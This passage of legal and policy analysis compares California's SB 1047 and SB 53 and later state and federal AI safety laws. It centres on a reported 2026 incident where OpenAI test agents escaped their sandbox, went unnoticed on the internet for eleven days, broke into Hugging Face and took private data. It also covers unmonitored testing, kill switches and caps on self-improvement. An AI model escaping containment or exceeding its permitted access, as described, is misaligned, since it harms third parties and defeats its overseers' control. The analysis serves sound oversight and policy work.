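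If the clock had started on 20 July, the report would have been due by 23 July, when the public already knew the main facts. An earlier report might have been more useful. The 72 hours also ran from when a developer learned facts that gave it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and an OpenAI team saw unauthorized internet access in late May. If that episode counted, the Attorney General would have heard about it roughly six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The episode probably did not count, because a few agents reaching the internet shows little about the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

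A broad definition also matters more for incidents that companies don't announce. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give the state detailed information about all of them. Under SB 1047, the state might have received reports of at least some of these without a subpoena. It would also have had to read many reports of minor failures, and the August 2024 amendments had dropped the Frontier Model Division, the proposed office that would have handled them.

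In August, OpenAI also said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law.

### Would the care duty have covered testing?

A duty to report an incident doesn't prevent it. Wiener's criticism would be much stronger if SB 1047 had also required OpenAI to run its tests more carefully, and the bill's text is awkward on this point.

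SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk and its duty to take reasonable care to implement safeguards before use did not apply to use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model. The agents' first escapes took place during training, so these provisions would not have covered them. The July tests were evaluations, so their exemption would have depended on whether they were "reasonable".

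OpenAI had a good reason to reduce some safeguards, because a test of whether a model can hack reveals little if the model refuses to try. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public models can make an attack on infrastructure during this test over 100 times less likely, but using them might also have hidden the model's capabilities.

Monitoring is different, because a developer can read a model's reasoning as it works without changing what the model does. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the incident by then, so July's version might have done worse. Even so, a court could have found it unreasonable to leave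 monitoring off while testing the hacking skills of a model with reduced safeguards, only days after agents had crashed part of the company's infrastructure.

OpenAI would have argued that it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining weaknesses nobody knew about. This is a fair defence of the sandbox but a less persuasive one of the monitoring, which exists partly to catch failures nobody foresaw.

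Other duties in SB 1047 had no exemption for testing. Before training, a developer had to adopt a safety protocol, which it then had to carry out as written. It also had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The section listed these among the steps required before training, so OpenAI might have argued that nothing it did in July could breach the duty of care. A court would probably have rejected this argument, since measures that could lapse on the first day of training would protect nobody. The duty of care therefore probably covered testing, though the drafters could have made this much clearer.

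The harder problem is that the duty concerned critical harm, and a break-in at Hugging Face isn't one. The Attorney General would have had to show that running these tests without monitoring created an unreasonable risk of something far worse. The Learned Hand formula helps him here because the precaution was cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring the tests would have cost $1 million and removed the risk of a $10 billion disaster. OpenAI should have paid for it if the chance of that disaster was above

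$1 million / $10 billion = 1 in 10,000

For a disaster at the bill's $500 million minimum, the figure would be 1 in 500. The state would still have needed a judge to accept an estimate like this, but the case would have been easier than one about delaying a release for months.

If the state had proved a violation of SB 1047, it could have obtained an injunction. It might also have collected a penalty, because the bill allowed penalties for property damage or theft and the agents took private data. For a model that cost $500 million in computing power (another invented figure), the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

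None of this shows that SB 1047 would have stopped the agents. A duty of reasonable care can prevent harm only if a company's staff notice what they are neglecting, and OpenAI's staff evidently hadn't. The bill's annual outside audit, required from January 2026, might have helped, since an auditor could have asked for a list of the tests that ran without monitoring.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

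Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that his department was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its experiments. No court has ruled on these claims. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it is a weak legal defence because a whole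 industry can be careless, as the *T.J. Hooper* case about tugboat radios showed.

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over a breach of almost any other statute. Frameworks have to address the internal use of models, and if OpenAI broke a promise in its framework when it ran these tests, it violated SB 53 whether or not it had to report the result. The state would first have to show that the policy OpenAI broke was part of the framework, and that a test counts as "internal use", which SB 53 doesn't define.

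Public nuisance comes closer to a care duty. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court explained that an activity is a public nuisance if it substantially and unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, and that judging this involves weighing the activity's harm against its usefulness. Bonta put his case more simply at his press conference: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." SB 1047's care duty would have required something close to that, but only for catastrophes. However, Bonta is relying on a doctrine that courts developed for polluted rivers and blocked roads, and OpenAI can argue that the danger to the general public was too speculative.

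The remedies are different as well. Barmann reports that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title asks for abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction and civil penalties. Penalties under the unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe no more than

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

The total could be far higher if a court counted each misleading public communication separately. But for a company of OpenAI's size, the injunction is the greater threat because it could change how the company tests its models.

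Online safety and consumer groups went further on 12 November, suing five leading AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

### Frameworks, and a dispute about one

Developers began publishing their frameworks around the time SB 53 took effect. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework.

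The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring specific safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any such model. OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model can also operate on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

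The dispute shows how much wording matters when companies write the rules that bind them. A court would have to interpret OpenAI's document much as it interprets a contract, but without a second party who negotiated the terms. OpenAI can also rewrite an unclear passage to match its own reading, as long as it publishes the change and the reason for it. But the Midas Project could make its complaint only because the document was public and OpenAI had a legal duty to follow it, whereas a year earlier the commitment would have been voluntary.

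Outsiders know much less about what the Office of Emergency Services has received. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send every few months. The office must publish anonymized totals every year starting in January 2027, so until then the public has no official count of the incidents reported in the law's first year. The office may have received a summary covering the models involved in the July incident, but it would be confidential.

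### Outside evaluators and the Carnegie report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research on an independent investigation of the misaligned behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. They published their report on the same day as OpenAI's. SB 53 relies heavily on published information, and it gives outside evaluators no right to see what is unpublished.

Companies therefore decide how much access evaluators get, and their employees have to work out what they may share. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees this autumn, one of whom confirmed that they had been its contact with METR and Redwood, according to Duball. OpenAI says the three violated its policies by mishandling sensitive information. SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator, even one the company has invited.

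*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's report on implementing the law (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma through the California Report's "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi and colleagues credit that approach with combining flexibility and independent accountability, and think it can produce practical evidence for federal policy.

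They also identify weaknesses. California needs more capable organizations to evaluate models, and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. Several basic implementation choices are still open, including how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident information.

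The July incident supports the concern about reporting more strongly than the praise for accountability. The best evidence about frontier AI risk in the law's first year came from a company that had been hacked, OpenAI's voluntary account, evaluators to whom OpenAI gave access, and an Attorney General using older laws. SB 53 may have contributed confidential reports that the public has not seen. But it did not require the disclosure that mattered most, and a company less willing to publish than OpenAI could have told the public much less.

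## California's 2026 return to mandatory standards

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, two months after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The order required the Government Operations Agency to carry out two new laws on AI auditing ahead of schedule and to study four ways of strengthening the state's AI safety laws. In November the agency went further than required and recommended mandatory safety standards that the state itself would set.

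### The executive order

A governor can give orders to state agencies but generally needs the Legislature to impose new duties on private companies, so the binding part of the order is modest. It moves up the main deadline in SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems, from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The agency must publish its criteria for approving these organizations by then. It must also have AB 1405's registry of AI auditors working by 1 December 2027.

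The order gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to report on whether at least four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, to audit them periodically;
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers produce under SB 53;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would keep testing;
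- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones.

Kuang pointed out that the kill switch requirement had been part of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 had not replaced that requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025 that SB 53 would require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to keep that ability.

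### SB 813 and the negligence defence it lost

In its original 2025 form, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have given developers protection from lawsuits if they submitted to private certification. Its sponsor, the organization Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The certifiers would have checked that developers exercised "heightened care", which sounds stricter than reasonable care.

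The legal protection shrank with almost every version.

| Version | What certification or an audit would do in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Give the developer a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | No defence or presumption listed |
| Signed, September 2026 | Count as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

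Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, had held a certificate when two amateurs used its model to grow a virus and infected their neighbours. Under the March 2025 text, the neighbours would have lost their lawsuit once Northgate produced the certificate, even if they could prove it had been careless or if they claimed strict liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this an "immunity shield" and warned that immunity removes a company's incentive to plan carefully. Both the Consumer Attorneys of California and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill.

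The May text, summarized in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have let the neighbours rebut the presumption, for example with the memo from Northgate's head of safety. The presumption would have given developers limited help, because people who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness. It would have mattered more if the neighbours had relied on a presumption of their own, such as the one that can arise when a defendant breaks a safety statute.

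The bill stalled that year. Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said it would return with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still mentions heightened care, but its only reference to a presumption is in a cost estimate that seems to date from an earlier version of the bill.

In July 2026, an Assembly committee added the clause that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The wording closely follows how SB 1047 described its four factors for judging reasonable care. Under the clause, Northgate can show a jury its audit, but the neighbours can reply that the auditor never tested for viruses. A judge would probably have admitted a relevant audit anyway, so the signed law changes negligence suits very little.

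The Legislature also removed most of the bill's regulatory structure. The July version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Amendments on 24 August deleted the commission and both levels of standards, and clarified that no company has to hire a verifier. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes the commission, but the signed text it reproduces does not include one. The signed text also drops "heightened care". It keeps a procedure for approving verifiers, along with working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who will help identify standards. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls this a "voluntary flexible framework".

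The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, doubted that audits would stay voluntary. If courts treat audits as relevant, companies may feel they have to buy one to protect themselves. The alliance wanted the law to say that the absence of an audit can't establish negligence on its own. The signed text says only that the law creates no liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". The alliance is probably right that companies would feel pressure to buy audits, but most of that pressure would come from ordinary negligence law. If every other leading developer hired a verifier and Northgate did not, the neighbours' lawyers could point that out even without SB 813.

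### AB 1405 and the shortage of auditors

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, now signed, creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. For example, the July 2025 version would have required auditors to register before doing any audit required by state law, describe their procedures publicly and keep their records for ten years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It would also have barred them from having a financial interest in a client beyond the fee, or taking a job with it within a year. The committee thought audits would produce records showing whether a company had exercised reasonable care.

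That version covered only audits that state law required, and at the time no such law existed for private AI companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills that once contained an audit requirement, including SB 53 and bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care. None of those requirements had become law by July 2026.

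The Business Software Alliance argued in 2025 against requiring audits of private companies, because the field lacked standards, professional rules and enough auditors. A year later it argued that California should not start approving auditors until the Legislature had decided which audits to require. Each argument is reasonable alone, but a state that accepted both would never require audits or approve auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 are a sensible way to start, since training and vetting auditors takes time and little is lost if the state later decides not to require audits.

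How to pay the verifiers is a harder problem. SB 813 lets them charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This leaves them with the same incentive to be lenient that SB 1047's auditors would have had. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly proposed paying AI evaluators with government money or from a common fund, so that they don't depend on any one developer.

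### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford. The table compares the vetoed bill with the recommendations that the Governor of California announced.

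| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | November 2026 recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers wrote their own protocols, subject to the care duty | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies | New |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent testing and verification through training, development and deployment | Returns, much expanded |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents without injury | More incidents than under SB 53 | Partly returns |
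| Ability to shut a model down | Developers needed it before training | Developers need a plan that outsiders have verified | Returns, with a check |
| Power to order a shutdown | A court, if the Attorney General asked | The state, immediately, in an emergency | New |
| Recursive self-improvement | No specific rule | Power to cap it | New |
| Care duty | Yes | None announced | Does not return |

Every recommendation in the table would need legislation to bind developers in general. For example, the agency can't widen SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident because the definition is in the statute. Newsom could do a little without the Legislature, such as refusing to buy AI systems from companies that reject outside verification. California's emergency law also lets a governor commandeer private property during a proclaimed emergency, though its drafters were not thinking of AI models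 and a company would surely challenge such an order.

**Emergency shutdown.** Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have needed a judge's order to shut down a model against its developer's wishes. The agency's proposal would let the state act at once. Reich remarked that a frontier developer's staff cafeteria gets more government oversight than its models do. The comparison fits here because a California health inspector who finds an imminent hazard can close a cafeteria on the spot, and the owner gets a hearing afterwards. Shutting down a model could do far more damage than closing a cafeteria, since hospitals or power companies might be relying on the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to take that risk into account.

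A shutdown power also depends on someone noticing the danger. In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, its agents were on the internet for eleven days before the company detected them. A kill switch would have made no difference during that time. It also can't shut down copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The Governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a situation in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. The fear is that each generation would build a more capable one faster than people could check it. A duty of care would work badly here because the precaution would be to give up some of a company's most valuable research, and a court would have no earlier accident from which to estimate the risk.

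Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who praised the report and said it includes a ban on recursive self-improvement. The Governor's office, however, describes a power to cap it. A ban would apply as soon as the law took effect, but a cap would apply only once an official imposed it. Either would need a better definition than "without human input", because a company could avoid either rule by having an employee click "approve" at each step.

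The order's plan to put verifiers inside laboratories covered only large frontier developers, but the agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies. The recommendation addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. It could also burden a five-person startup that makes recipe software. A sensible law would set lighter standards, or no standards, for products like that.

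### Who decides what is safe enough, and when

Under a care duty, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release, and a court may later decide that it was wrong. Under a specified standard, the state decides in advance what every developer must do or achieve, and a verifier can check each developer's compliance before release.

Suppose California required outside experts to try at least 3,000 times to get instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and allowed a release only if the model refused every time. Under the same 3/*n* rule that applied to uneventful releases, the state could then be 95% confident that the model would fail to refuse in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind.

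Northgate would have failed because its biologists had already obtained the instructions by splitting up the question. It would have had to fix the model before releasing it, whether or not the delay was worth $30 million. Eastmoor could not have released its model after two days of questioning either. Under reasonable care, a court deciding either case would have had to consider the chance of mass deaths, and estimates of that chance from Northgate's own teams differed by a factor of 1,000.

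The invented rule is easier to apply because a model's refusal rate is easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that a catastrophe is unlikely, since attackers keep trying questions until one works, and a developer could train its model to refuse exactly the sort of question that testers ask. A company could also pass while knowing about a weakness that the test didn't cover. A duty of care would apply to that company, but only a lawsuit would enforce it.

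The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that specifying a rule in advance is most worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, because officials can work out the answer once for everyone to use. Car brakes fit this description, but frontier models fit it poorly because a few companies release a few models a year and each can do new things. Still, a verdict after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it, which is a strong reason to write specific rules for whatever testers already know how to measure and use a duty of care for the rest.

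American car law combines specified standards with ordinary liability. Manufacturers must meet federal safety standards, but under the statute, meeting them does not exempt a company from liability. California could do the same by leaving negligence law alone. A developer that failed a state test and then caused the kind of injury the test was meant to prevent would probably face a presumption of negligence. Victims would have a better argument for that presumption than they do under SB 53, where the company chose the promise it broke. Specified standards would then be the law's main way of preventing injuries, and reasonable care would matter mainly in lawsuits afterward.

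The proposal for who would set the standards also changed between September and November. The order proposed that verification follow standards that an independent verification organization considered adequate. The agency recommended that the state set the baseline, which is safer because verifiers competing for clients might otherwise accept weaker standards to win them. But three months before that recommendation, the Legislature had deleted the commission that would have written such standards.

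In 2024, Amodei had worried that auditors and officials would enforce an ambiguous standard of care before any harm occurred. In June 2026, he asked for stricter regulation than SB 1047 had contained. In an essay quoted by the Assembly committee, he compared frontier models to aircraft and said that a qualified third party should test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He said the government should block or reverse the release of any model that failed. His two positions are compatible because a published test is less ambiguous than a standard of reasonable care. But he had also argued in 2024 that nobody knew enough to write good tests, and California would now have to write them.

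### The proposed California AI Safety Commission

A proposed ballot initiative would have created much of this system without the Legislature. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a seven-member California AI Safety Commission that would have certified frontier companies' plans every year, delayed some increases in their systems' capabilities and issued emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophe. Companies would have funded the commission through fees and yearly assessments of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue.

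The penalties were far harsher than anything in SB 1047 or SB 53. The commission could have fined a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue, which for a company earning $2 billion in the state would be

0.20 × $2 billion = $400 million

Under the initiative, executives could have owed up to $1 million for a knowing violation, or gone to prison for two to six years for certain willful conduct. Private citizens could also have sued to enforce it. It evidently did not become law, because two weeks after the November election the Government Operations Agency was still recommending that the state acquire similar powers.

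### Too much for industry, too slow for safety groups

Industry groups made their main objections to SB 813 before the November report came out, but most of those objections also apply to the report. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could know enough to write standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That is a good argument against standards for all AI companies, but a weaker one against a few tests for frontier models. The Assembly committee suggested more staff or specialized working groups as a remedy.

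The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. Mandatory standards should go through that process, but it can take many months, and a test written for one generation of models may be out of date by the time it applies to the next. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, answered that a standing body could at least update its standards faster than the Legislature could amend a statute. Aviation regulators update their standards this way, though aircraft change more slowly than AI models.

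TechNet warned that Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own verification schemes, so companies might face conflicting definitions of good practice. The Business Software Alliance preferred international standards, which thousands of experts already help to write. Newsom responded by asking Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports harmonized frameworks, along with independent assessments and government evaluations before models are deployed. These proposals are close to the agency's recommendations on testing, but they do not include a state power to order a shutdown.

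Newsroom America collected public reactions from the Governor's press releases, so unsurprisingly almost all were favourable. Even so, several supporters wanted faster action. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use powers he already had. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wanted him and the Legislature to act immediately. Becerra said that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises" and promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

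Their concern about delay is justified. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 will normally take effect on 1 January 2028, and an agency may then need months to write the standards. Legislators could save time with a special session, or with a two-thirds vote to make the law effective immediately. Otherwise, the first mandatory test could come two years or more after the break-in that prompted it, and verification in California will remain voluntary until then.

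## New York, Illinois and Congress: the same choice made elsewhere

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, when California's SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Like SB 1047, the act banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted a rewrite that was based on SB 53 and dropped the ban.

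### New York's release ban

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores had built their act mainly on safety plans that developers would publish and follow. The blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* describes the June text as "centrally a transparency bill". But according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, developers also had to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that they could not deploy a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act set the threshold for critical harm at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

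Northgate, the invented company that cut its virus tests short, would have struggled to meet both duties. Its head of safety estimated the chance of mass deaths at 1 in 1,000, and its filter blocked only the questions that testers had already asked. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the state's Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Under the final law, Northgate could release the model with that filter, and its main offence would be skipping tests it had promised to run.

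New York governors can bargain over a bill after it passes. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, explain that Hochul often agrees to sign a bill she might otherwise veto, in return for a "chapter amendment", a second bill that changes the first. In one negotiation, Hochul made a change similar to California's move from a care duty to a disclosure duty, which took a veto by Newsom and a new bill a year later.

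Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The release ban was briefly part of New York law, but the chapter amendment removed it in early 2026, before it took effect. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul had opened the negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 and legislators won a few changes to strengthen it. The final maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

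Lawyers' accounts conflict on whether she also removed an audit requirement, though the final law has none. Cooley says the original act required a yearly independent audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* attributes that requirement to the bill as introduced. MultiState is probably right, because IAPP's summary of the original act mentions annual safety reviews but no outside auditor.

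### Was uniformity a good reason?

The public argument for the rewrite was mostly that New York should match California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and startups had been urging the state to follow SB 53 more closely. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes concern about a "compliance patchwork" for developers that operate nationally.

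This is a good reason to share definitions and reporting forms, since having two slightly different versions of each costs money without making anyone safer. It is a weaker reason to drop the ban, because SB 53 never requires anyone to release a model, so a company can obey both SB 53 and a release ban. New York also departed from California where legislators insisted on it, with a higher penalty for repeat violations and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of 15 days. Uniformity doesn't explain why those differences were acceptable and the ban was not. A better argument for dropping the ban would have been the one critics had made against SB 1047, that nobody could yet say what risk was unreasonable.

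The shorter deadline may achieve less than it appears to. Berman and Oberfield quote a description of the December deal in which the 72 hours run from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, a company could debate the matter internally for a month and still report on time. SB 1047's reporting period would have started once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

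New York also kept California's narrow definition of an incident. Its clause on deceptive models, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is almost identical to SB 53's. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore have raised much the same doubts in New York about whether it counted as an incident, and New York's faster deadline applies only to events that do.

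The definition of catastrophic risk also retains little of the language of reasonable care. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the definition identical in the two states. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. He meant this as reassurance that companies need not "catastrophize". It is less reassuring for the public, because the dangers that surprise developers are the easiest for a company to leave out.

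New York's RAISE Act also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This addition could matter more over time, because the office could require more detailed frameworks without waiting for legislators. The office probably couldn't restore the release ban, since an agency normally has to stay within the duties its statute creates.

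### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). He signed it two days before OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet, so the law was not a response to the Hugging Face incident.

Most of the act will look familiar. It requires a published framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Large developers must report an incident to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that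 victims can't sue under the act.

Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, and the July 2025 text of SB 53 would have required them from 2030.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mostly means whether it has followed its own framework. This makes a company's promises more reliable, since Northgate could not have hidden three missing weeks of tests from a competent auditor. But it doesn't make those promises more demanding. Eastmoor, the invented company whose framework promises only that two employees will question the model for two days, could pass every year.

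Illinois did not pair the audit with a duty of care. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical apart from the audit. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise groups the three laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

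| | California | New York, final text | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Care duty | None | None | None |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | None | None; removed from the June 2025 text | None |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

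Pritzker signed SB 315, but a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from lawsuits. According to *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*, a developer whose model helped cause 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, could have escaped liability if it published its safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. The post cites a WIRED report that OpenAI backed SB 3444.

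SB 3444 would have removed the duty of reasonable care for the largest disasters while leaving it in place for small ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so carelessness alone is not enough. Northgate might still have been liable, because its chief executive knew about the weakness and released the model anyway. Eastmoor probably would not have been liable, because it had hardly looked for weaknesses. Such a law would have given developers a financial reason not to investigate their own models too closely.

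New York and Illinois reached the same result as California mostly by following it, so the three states' agreement is weak evidence that each weighed a care duty and rejected it. Hochul began with California's text, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled on the other two. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment had already observed state bills moving from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Companies then had a reason to promote the shared framework. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed it as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls this "reverse federalism".

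### From a federal duty of care to three bills

Congress started with the same approach as the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as an attempt to turn the three states' rules into federal law. After the Hugging Face incident, federal proposals became much stricter than the state laws.

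The language of care returned in September, when Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

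This would have differed from SB 1047's care duty by requiring the developer to produce evidence of its own care, before any accident and without a lawsuit. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to identify what the developer should have done. The standard would have been reasonable care, but the burden would have resembled that of the older "reasonable assurance" text.

In a letter on 16 September, advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for independent audits and for mandatory standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). A duty of care, by contrast, leaves developers to work out what safety requires, and the groups no longer trusted companies to do that.

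By December, Congress had moved closer to the groups' position. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. As they describe the bills, none relies on a general duty of care. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

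| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
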